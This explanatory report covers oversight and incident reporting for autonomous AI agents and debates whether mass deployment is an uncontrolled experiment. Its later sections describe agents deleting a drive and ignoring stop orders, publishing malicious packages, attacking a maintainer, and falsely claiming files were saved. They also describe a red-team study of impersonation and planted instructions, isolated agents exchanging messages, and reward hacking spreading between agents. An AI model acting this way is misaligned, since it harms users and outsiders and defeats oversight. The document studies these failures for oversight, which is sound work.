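# Oversight and Incident Reporting for Widely Deployed Autonomous AI Agents

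## Autonomous agents and how widely they are used

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser, a code shell or a bank account, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot can only answer questions about flights. By the end of 2026, anyone in the United States could give an agent access to their email and a means of payment, using a service that was free or cost $20 a month.

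Oversight of agents means noticing when an agent does something harmful or forbidden, finding out why, and preventing a repeat. Incident reporting is the part of oversight in which someone who knows of a failure tells someone who can act on it. An incident is an event in which an agent's behaviour causes harm or crosses a limit people have set for it. A near miss is an event that could plausibly have become an incident but did not. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting both. The arrangements for agents are new and partial, and they differ from country to country. No single body monitors all the agents in use.

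### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a clerk in a small firm's accounts office tells the firm's agent to pay the invoice that came from the printing company this morning.

The agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own, so ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, does that. The scaffolding sends the model the clerk's instruction, a list of the available tools, and a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for every task. The model outputs a request to search the inbox for the printer's name. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next output is a request to open the attachment, then one to check the amount against the purchase records, then one to transfer £840. Faults can start in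 the scaffolding as well as in the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because the scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages.

An agent's tools determine what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts them into three kinds. Perception tools read data (the inbox search), reasoning tools analyse it (a calculator), and action tools change something outside the agent (the transfer). NIST, the US standards agency, adds other criteria, including whether a tool can write as well as read, whether anyone can undo its effects, and how easily people can observe its use. By these criteria, a bank transfer needs more care than a calendar entry.

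Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. The accounts office might allow payments only to known suppliers and require the clerk's approval above £500. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, not on which tools it has. The same coding agent can stop at every command or complete a whole task from a single prompt, and one such setting is called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Payment systems can also limit an agent's access. Meta's consumer agent Muse shops with a single-use card number that the payments company Stripe issues for each purchase, so the agent never holds the user's real card details (as described at launch in Wheatley, 2026, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*).

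Finally, the scaffolding provides memory by storing notes between sessions and feeding them back to the model later. The printer's account number from July is therefore still available in August, but a wrong number would also persist.

### The parties

Several organisations and people are involved in that one payment. The model developer trained the model. The agent builder wrote the scaffolding and the system prompt, chose the tools and sells the product. The deployer is the firm, which put the agent to work and gave it access to the mailbox and the bank account. The clerk is the user. The printer is an affected third party, since it never agreed to deal with an agent but has to wait for its money if the transfer goes wrong.

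These roles often overlap. OpenAI builds consumer agents, called Dots, and also trains the models behind them. A person who connects a Dot to a private email account is both deployer and user. More commonly, the builder and the developer are separate companies. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that only the leading laboratories and Chinese developers use their own models.

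*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses a hypothetical case to show why the division matters. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The builder, which the paper calls the "system deployer", could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to delegate shopping to a system with a known record of mistakes, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they make no strong recommendation on how to divide that accountability.

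Each party likewise knows only part of what went wrong. If the accounts agent pays the wrong people, the printer knows only that it wasn't paid. The firm knows what access it gave the agent. The builder may have a record of each step the agent took, and the developer is best placed to notice when the same model has made the same mistake for someone else.

### What the adoption figures measure

Meta has published the largest recent figure for a single consumer agent. Muse opened to the American public on 8 September 2026. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it every day. According to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million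 Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way each week. Counts of Muse users that autumn therefore range from about 2.5 million to more than 10 million, depending on how "user" is defined.

Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. Demand in the first week was so high that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits.

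Public information about Dots covers their availability but little else. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers who paid $100 a month. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) gives no number of users. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Employees there may have access to an agent they didn't request, which makes it hard to define "adoption" by a company.

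Surveys of businesses do not fill the gap. One that Stein cites covered 306 practitioners, of whom only 86 had agents in deployment. It found that 68% limited their agents' autonomy, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. But the people surveyed were already working on agents, so their answers cannot show what share of all companies use them. Studies of a single product cover only that product's users. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) drew on hundreds of millions of interactions, all with the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser.

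Stein studied the tools that agents can use. Most large agent developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. To let agents use a calendar or a crypto wallet, for example, a developer publishes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools. Many of these servers are in public repositories, where anyone can count them. Stein began with 73,338 candidates, removed duplicates, documentation and unrelated code, and was left with 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model classified each tool. Human experts who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether it worked in a narrow setting or an open one.

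Action tools, which do things rather than only look things up, made up 36% of the tools but 65% of the downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose quickly from 27% at the start of the 16-month period, although *How are AI Agents used?*, the summary on the UK AI Security Institute's website, gives the starting figure as 24%. General-purpose tools, which work in open environments by controlling a web browser or a whole computer, for example, made up 14% of the tools and 45% of the downloads. The two categories overlap heavily. According to the summary, 95% of downloads of general-purpose tools were of tools that can act. It also reports that the number of servers able to execute payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, with a concentration in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be irreversible.

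These data are good evidence about tools but weaker evidence about their use. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. Downloads count installations, which may include a repeat each time a programmer sets up a new virtual machine, and they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. The counts also exclude tools that run on remote servers, which need no download, and the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude's web app. Software and IT tools account for 90% of downloads, which suggests that developers do most of the downloading. Stein cautions that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production.

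Nobody has a total for agent use, partly because the available figures measure different things, including accounts, weekly prompts, subscription plans and installations, and so cannot be added together. Many user surveys do not separate agents from chatbots. There is also no obvious unit to count, since one programmer may run a dozen agents in an afternoon and one company's customer-service agent may deal with thousands of people. Some agents leave no record with any company that could count them.

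### Hosted agents and agents on a user's own machine

Muse is a hosted agent that runs in Meta's cloud, so the instructions, the model's output and the tool calls all pass through computers that Meta controls. The provider of a hosted agent can, in principle, check millions of accounts for problems at once, suspend an account, or quickly change the agent for every user. Providers vary considerably in how much they monitor and what they disclose about it.

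A company that hosts an agent may still be unable to see what it does. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports from the same October call that Zuckerberg has announced a "Muse Confidential VM" that would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content. This is attractive for someone who has connected a bank account and ten years of email, but it would also remove much of the information Meta could use to notice or reconstruct a failure.

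At the other extreme, a person downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to copy, and runs it with free scaffolding on a personal computer. The developer cannot see what the agent does, recall the copy or switch it off. If the accounts office worked this way, the only record of the payment run would be whatever the office chose to keep. The bank would see a transfer, but an ordinary transfer doesn't show that an agent made it.

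Many coding agents run their scaffolding on the user's machine and send each step to a model in the developer's data centre. The developer can read these requests and refuse them, but cannot see what else happens on the user's machine.

Rules that place every duty on the model developer work best for hosted agents and fail for local ones. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make this point about New York's new AI law, which applies to the developers of the most expensive models. They argue that developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents, so reporting should extend along the whole deployment supply chain to include builders and deployers, who are far more numerous than developers and mostly much smaller. Reaching them would be costly, so Matias and Zhang ask for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

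### From detection to correction

Industries with long experience of accidents handle them in a cycle. For agents, the cycle has five steps: detect, report, investigate, share and correct. Ezell and colleagues describe how organisations in aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect detailed data on accidents and near misses, review individual cases, look for patterns across many cases, and change their practices accordingly.

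Suppose the printer's invoice was a forgery and the £840 went to a fraudster. The bank's fraud team might detect this within minutes, or the real printer might notice a month later. The bank and the police can't do anything about the agent, so someone then has to report the fraud to a party that can. An investigator needs the activity log, which records the agent's inputs, the model's reasoning text and the tool calls. Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause. The system may have a flaw, such as a system prompt with no instruction to check account numbers. The context may contain a problem, such as hidden instructions in the PDF or broader access to the bank than the job needed. The agent may also have made a processing error, such as misreading the clerk's request. One event can involve all three, and a different party would have to remedy each.

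Sharing means reporting the finding to other builders and deployers whose agents have the same weakness. Correction is the change made in response, such as adding a confirmation step for new account numbers, lowering the payment limit, or training the model further. Detection is then needed to check whether the change worked.

Ezell and colleagues judge existing public databases of AI incidents insufficient for agents. These databases depend on voluntary submissions and largely on public information, so they usually lack the reasoning text and browsing history that would explain how, for example, a forged invoice got past an agent.

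People who say this field lacks coordination mean that firms and countries have no common definitions of an incident, channels for reporting one, or duties to use those channels. Companies separately monitor their own products, and some governments have passed reporting laws. But Matias and Zhang find no standards for AI incidents, and conclude that transparency efforts will stay unreliable until someone writes them.

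The gap matters more because so many agents share a few models. Suppose agents at three firms in different countries pay the same forged invoice. The agents come from different builders but run on the same model. The first firm writes the loss off as a bookkeeping error. The second complains to its software supplier, which adjusts its product and tells no one. The third informs its bank. The model's developer might still connect the three cases if the model is hosted and the developer keeps the logs and has a reason to search them, but no one would be able to connect them if the firms run downloaded copies.

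## Whether mass deployment is an uncontrolled experiment

If no one can connect three firms that paid the same forged invoice, their losses teach little. Some critics see the whole release of agents this way, as an experiment on the public that nobody controls. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, made the charge in a lecture in Berlin on 6 November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, he said that "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" and that a dozen people are running it.

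Bengio was speaking about AI as a whole, although seven weeks earlier he had named autonomous agents as the central threat in an interview published in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In a panel discussion that Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* summarises, the historian Yuval Noah Harari also called AI an experiment, a massive historical one whose consequences may stay hidden for decades or centuries. No measurement made in 2026 could confirm or refute his version of the claim.

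The claim that mass deployment is an uncontrolled experiment is easier to examine in a narrower form. In that form, "experiment" means that companies have given agents to millions of people before anyone knows how often the agents fail, and "uncontrolled" means that they have done so without arrangements that would limit the harm or let others learn from it.

### What the two words mean

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little operational experience with it to readily judge its benefits and risks from experience. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a good deal about running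 reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, an agent may have a long record of searching inboxes but almost none of paying invoices.

By this definition, agents are experimental, as was nearly every important technology when it was new. Van de Poel argues that any release will bring surprises, so he asks what makes such an experiment acceptable rather than condemning technologies for being experimental.

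Whether deployment is "uncontrolled" is harder to judge because the word has two meanings. In a clinical trial, the control is a comparison group, while in everyday speech something is under control if someone can steer and stop it. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, reports the philosopher Peter Kroes's argument that the scientific meaning breaks down once the experiment takes place in society. It also describes Viola Schiaffonati's distinction between control that relies on anticipating what will happen and control that people exercise after release. A company that cannot predict what its agent will do may still control it after release if it watches closely and can intervene.

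Van de Poel sets out sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment. He derived them from four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) after comparing three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code. Five of the six tests below come from these conditions. The sixth, a comparison group, comes from the scientific meaning of "control". It is not among his conditions because he expects society to learn by trial and error rather than by testing hypotheses. He warns against using the conditions as a checklist. Each is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, so an experiment that fails one may still be acceptable.

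### Six tests

A controlled experiment needs a comparison group. Suppose 200 firms want to try payment agents. A controlled trial would give agents to 100 of them at random, leave clerks in charge at the others, and count the misdirected payments in both groups. The public figures for Muse count users and purchases, which cannot replace such a comparison. Clerks pay forged invoices too, so without a baseline even a long list of agent failures cannot show that agents made matters worse. Almost all ordinary product launches also lack a comparison group. Software companies do run randomised trials, but mostly to compare two versions of a product, rather than to compare using the product with not using it. Staged releases can create rough comparisons by accident. For example, Dots reached American subscribers before European ones, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

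**Systematic measurement.** Van de Poel asks for monitoring of data and risks that also respects privacy. This is feasible for the provider of a hosted agent but not for the developer of a downloaded model. Ordinary software is comparatively easy to monitor because a program that crashes can automatically send its developer a report. But an agent can pay the wrong account without any component failing, so a person or another program has to notice the mistake.

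Many clinical trials have a stopping rule, under which an independent committee sees the results as they come in and can halt the trial at a threshold fixed in advance. Van de Poel's condition is looser, requiring that the people in charge be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. OpenAI showed some willingness in August 2026, when it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as one reason preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's own safety framework. A level fixed beforehand resembles a stopping rule, but this one concerns what a model can do rather than how much harm its users have suffered, and OpenAI applied it to its own model. Ordinary products rarely come with a stated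 failure rate at which the maker will withdraw them, although regulators can force recalls of cars and medicines.

**Consent.** Van de Poel thinks individual consent is the wrong standard for technology. No one can identify everybody a new technology might affect, and asking them all would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information a rational person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. He proposes instead that people be told about the experiment, that a democratically legitimate body approve it, and that those affected be able to influence it and withdraw. He adds extra protection for vulnerable people to guard against a majority sacrificing a minority. An agent's user accepts its terms and can disconnect it, but the printing company waiting for its £840 never agreed to anything and has no way to withdraw. Ordinary launches also fail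 much of this test, since the public was never asked to approve email, for example, despite the spam that followed.

Single-use card numbers and payment limits contain the harm one agent can do on one occasion. Van de Poel also wants the people in charge to scale up deliberately, so that early mistakes stay small and people can learn from them. Muse reached millions of people within weeks, which left little time for such learning. OpenAI's release of Dots was more gradual, starting on a more expensive plan, though companies also use price tiers for commercial reasons. Many popular apps grow as fast as demand allows, but fast growth is riskier for agents than for recipe apps, because a faulty agent can send money and messages to people who never installed it.

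The relevant conditions are that the set-up is flexible enough to avoid lock-in and that any harm can be reversed or at least compensated. Meta can change or suspend a hosted agent, but a recall like the one the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for would not reach copies of an open-weight model on people's own computers. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, argues that the notion of an experiment suggests someone can cancel or adjust it. By that reasoning, calling a release an experiment is too generous if no one can withdraw it.

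Even a hosted agent becomes harder to withdraw over time. Van de Poel cites David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma: while a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, society depends on it. A firm that has given its payment run to an agent and moved its clerks to other work can't quickly return to the old arrangement.

Mass deployment of agents has no comparison group and lacks the consent of third parties, but the same is true of spreadsheets and phones, and few people call those uncontrolled experiments. The argument that deploying agents is an uncontrolled experiment therefore has to rest mainly on whether the effects can be measured, contained and reversed, or on a reason to hold agents to a higher standard than other software.

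### Why critics want a higher standard

Bengio compares AI with aviation, construction and pharmaceuticals. Companies in those industries must demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, he said in Berlin, while AI companies do much of the evaluation of their own systems. The comparison holds only to the extent that an AI system resembles the products of those industries. An agent that edits calendars, for example, might not need a licence, since a calendar app doesn't need one.

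Bengio expects something worse than a faulty calendar because of how AI systems are trained. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he writes that the system keeps behaving after training as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings would help with almost any goal, so a system can acquire those tendencies without anyone asking for them. A larger model trained for longer is also better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including actions its developers did not want. Bengio concludes that misbehaviour could grow more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

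He presents these explanations as hypotheses. He also has a stake in a different kind of AI, which LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is developing. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero. But if he is right, a good safety record with this year's agents is weak evidence that next year's will be safe.

A separate argument is that the individual model is the wrong thing to test. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, compares the EU's AI Act, which centres on evaluating models, with financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks and paid too little attention to the system they formed. Interacting agents may likewise behave in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. For example, if the AI purchasing agents of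 a thousand firms read the same report of a paper shortage and each sensibly ordered six months' supply, their combined orders could cause the shortage.

Bengio argues that agents with overlapping goals can each do better by communicating with the others, which could lead to more deliberate coordination. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, as Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) recounts. Testing every pair among 1,200 agents would mean checking 719,400 pairs, before considering any larger group. Those agents belonged to one company and were working on similar tasks, whereas agents in ordinary use have different owners who want different things. This may make cooperation less likely, but it may also produce conflicts that would never appear in a laboratory.

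Fortunato thinks people are more likely to lose control gradually than in one event. An agent does a narrow task well, so its owner gives it more tools, and later lets it work longer without supervision. Each step is reasonable, but people eventually lose effective control of the work and keep only formal authority over it. Neither a launch review nor a single user's bad experience would reveal this.

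*AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) recalls the steam-age industrialists who argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, while deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. The paper argues that social media followed the same pattern, in which the benefits went to those who moved first and the harms fell on people with little say. Two cases cannot establish a general law, and both technologies stayed in use, but they show that a product can succeed commercially for decades while it harms people, so popularity is poor evidence of safety.

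### Why others reject the label

OpenAI argues that gradual release is itself a method of control. In what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three purposes: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to let people have the benefits. Earlier, after its first two years of offering language models to outside developers, the company reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it would not have learned this from research alone.

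The strategy depends on progress being fairly smooth. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the faults of the current one are a guide to the faults of the next. A sudden jump in capability would make those lessons less useful. Fortune (2025) reported a different objection from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, who said the company's account of its approach favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under the approach he describes, critics would have to show that a model is too dangerous, whereas a drug company has to show that its own product is safe enough to sell.

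An episode from 2026 supports part of OpenAI's case. A small number of its staff were using a model trained for long-running tasks when they saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It restored limited access only after finding that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in later use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

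The episode is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss. But there were few users, they worked for the developer, and the company could stop everything at once. These features come close to meeting van de Poel's conditions on monitoring, stopping and scaling. A launch to millions of people outside the company would lack most of them. The episode therefore supports releasing agents in small steps more than releasing them widely.

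Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI needs an exceptional standard. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and the slower process in which organisations change how they work to use them. They argue that in high-stakes settings, safety requirements and institutional habits limit how fast organisations can change, which leaves time to notice problems and respond. They prefer policies that make society more resilient over policies that try to stop particular systems from existing, and they expect familiar engineering methods, such as fail-safes and minimal access rights, to provide much of the control.

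The adoption of Muse fits this picture better than it first appears to. Most people who set up an agent did not use it daily, and setting one up is a smaller commitment than reorganising a hospital around it. Van de Poel's framework also accommodates the point about resilience. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trying to prevent every foreseeable risk often weakens people's ability to cope with unforeseen ones.

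Some controls already exist, although no single body runs them. If the accounts office's agent pays a forger, the bank's fraud checks may stop the transfer. The office's contract may require the agent's builder to compensate it, and a court may hold someone liable. A security team can restrict which systems the agent reaches, and a dissatisfied customer can cancel. If these measures count as controls, mass deployment is more accurately described as uncoordinated than as uncontrolled.

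How well these dispersed controls work depends on what people find out. Customers can't leave a product over failures at other firms if those failures were never made public. Fortunato argues that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and works poorly when a loss emerges from thousands of interactions between agents. Contracts protect the parties who sign them, and the printing company is not one of them. The defence based on dispersed controls therefore depends on measurement, as the critics' case does.

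### How much testing would be enough

Testing before release cannot fully measure an agent's failure rate, because even a perfect record only puts an upper bound on it. If an agent fails on each use with probability *p*, and the uses are independent, the chance that *n* uses in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3. After *n* uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

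An agent that completes 100 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, or about 474,000 runs if one fails.

If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users gave it one task a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 25 failures a day, or about 9,000 a year. A team that could carefully check 1,000 tasks a day would need 300 days to rule out a higher rate, while users would get through the same number of tasks in about three hours. The developer might well have replaced the model before the team finished.

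Developers can automate tests and run 300,000 simulated tasks much faster than any team could check them by hand. But the rule assumes that the uses are independent and resemble real ones. If a tester runs 300 different invoices 1,000 times each, and the agent handles a given invoice the same way every time, the effective number of uses is 300 and the bound is 1%. The tester also cannot include a forgery that no one has invented yet, or the other agents that this one will interact with. Forgers look for cases in which an agent fails and repeat them, so a failure rate measured before release may not hold afterwards.

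Some learning therefore has to happen in use. Under Van de Poel's first condition, developers should still exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. How much anyone can then learn from a release depends on how many failures people detect and report. If they report a share *d* of failures, *n* uses without a report put an upper bound of about 3/(*nd*) on the failure rate. If they report every failure, 300,000 uses without a report rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. If they report only one failure in a hundred, the same number of uses rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000, and reaching the original bound would take 30 million uses without a report.

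The public figures for Muse and Dots do not include *d*, and complaints alone are not enough to estimate it, because nobody complains about a failure they didn't notice. A provider could estimate it by fully checking several thousand randomly chosen completed tasks and comparing the failures it finds with those users had already reported. Until someone does this for a given agent, a low number of complaints could mean either that the agent seldom fails or that its failures go unnoticed.

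## What goes wrong when agents are in ordinary use

Much of the public evidence about agent failures comes from screenshots posted by users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for such posts on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. It looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or deployers intended, and for related behaviour such as open disobedience. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Any harm they caused was mostly minor or easy to undo, and none was catastrophic.

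### Deleted files, exposed data and a public attack

One user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear the cache, which normally means deleting temporary files. The agent ran a deletion command on the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder, without asking for confirmation. The user lost years of photographs and client work, possibly for good.

Another user repeatedly told an agent to stop as it deleted and archived hundreds of emails. The agent continued, and later acknowledged that it had violated the instructions. It ran on OpenClaw, free scaffolding that people install on their own computers. A stop message in a chat is only more text for the model to process, so disconnecting the mailbox would have been a more reliable way to end the deletions.

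An agent can also expose data by giving bad advice. The Information reported in March 2026 that an engineer at Meta had asked an agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed it, and for about two hours engineers could see a large amount of company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Restricting the agent's access to the data would not have prevented this, because the data was exposed by a person acting on the agent's advice.

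Some incidents affect people who have never used the agent. In one, an OpenClaw agent suggested making dummy packages for teaching on npm, a public registry where programmers download code. It obtained the user's credentials and published malicious packages to the registry. It kept going when the user told it to stop, and the user could not remove the packages because the agent had caused problems with two-factor authentication. The evidence is an email exchange with a malware expert rather than a record of the session.

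The incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored highest, at 8 out of 9, also harmed an outsider. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh published an account of it and the agent's owner released the system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this.

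The people who lost something or were attacked by the agent could see that something was wrong, but other failures are harder to notice because the agent reports success. One user twice asked a coding agent to check that it had saved some files, and both times it said it had. The files existed only in the model's working context, and the user lost them when the software compressed that context to save space. An owner who relies on an agent's own reports would not discover a failure like this until they needed the missing work.

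### Six agents and twenty researchers

Users seldom try to make their own agents fail, but strangers may. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents, in a study reported in *Agents of Chaos*. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, using OpenClaw. It had an email account, file storage, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell (a program for running commands). Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but most tests came from people with no authority over it.

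Several of the eleven case studies concerned whose instructions an agent would follow. A researcher who claimed to be short of time got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, declined to reveal a Social Security number that appeared in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis supplied it, including the number and the owner's bank details.

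Impersonation worked when the attacker changed channels. A researcher took the owner's display name on Discord, and Ash detected the trick because the user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. After the two weeks had ended, another researcher used the same method to make Ash email an invented accusation to everyone on its mailing list.

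A slower attack relied on a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added instructions disguised as holidays. On "Agents' Security Test Day", for example, Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

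In two cases Ash went much further than the situation required. In one, a researcher asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after the researcher approved what Ash called the "nuclear" option, it wiped its own email set-up, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In the other, a researcher complained that Ash had published people's names without consent, and the researcher dismissed every remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users, until its owner told it to stay.

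Agents also wasted resources. Two agents told to respond to each other's messages did so for about an hour, and a request to monitor a file left two programs running with no end point. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled a mail server. Another failure came from the model's supplier, whose service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and gave only "unknown error" as the reason. In the remaining case, which was benign, one agent taught another how to download research papers.

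Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often agents fail, and a meaningful rate can't be calculated from their eleven cases, six agents and two weeks. One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a rate requires a count of all attempts, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Agents also declined to forge an email's sender and resisted more than a dozen variations of an attack that used fake authority tags.

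The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. A user who follows that advice is less exposed to the Discord attacks. But any agent that reads incoming email still takes in text from strangers, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions in that text from the information.

### How cheating spreads between agents

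Ash's constitution reached a second agent through an ordinary message. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how bad behaviour spreads this way. The 17 experiments, whose designs and predictions were fixed in advance, involved 20,111 agents, each one session of a model. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna accounted for 16,129 of them.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of automatic tests for its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

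Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could also open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, with each submission labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even if each agent rarely cheats, a large team may well include one that does. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If an automatic check then accepts that agent's code, the others have an example to copy. Vaid planted the first cheat in some experiments, but in another, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases with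 that sentence and in 4 of 68 without it.

Catching a cheat did not undo its influence. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the file went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more, but their effect depended on timing. After a warning about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

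Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and each network contained one planted cheater. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings. Neighbours might cheat for a shared reason, such as a problem that makes cheating easy, so the experiments that changed only a label are stronger evidence that one agent's behaviour caused another's.

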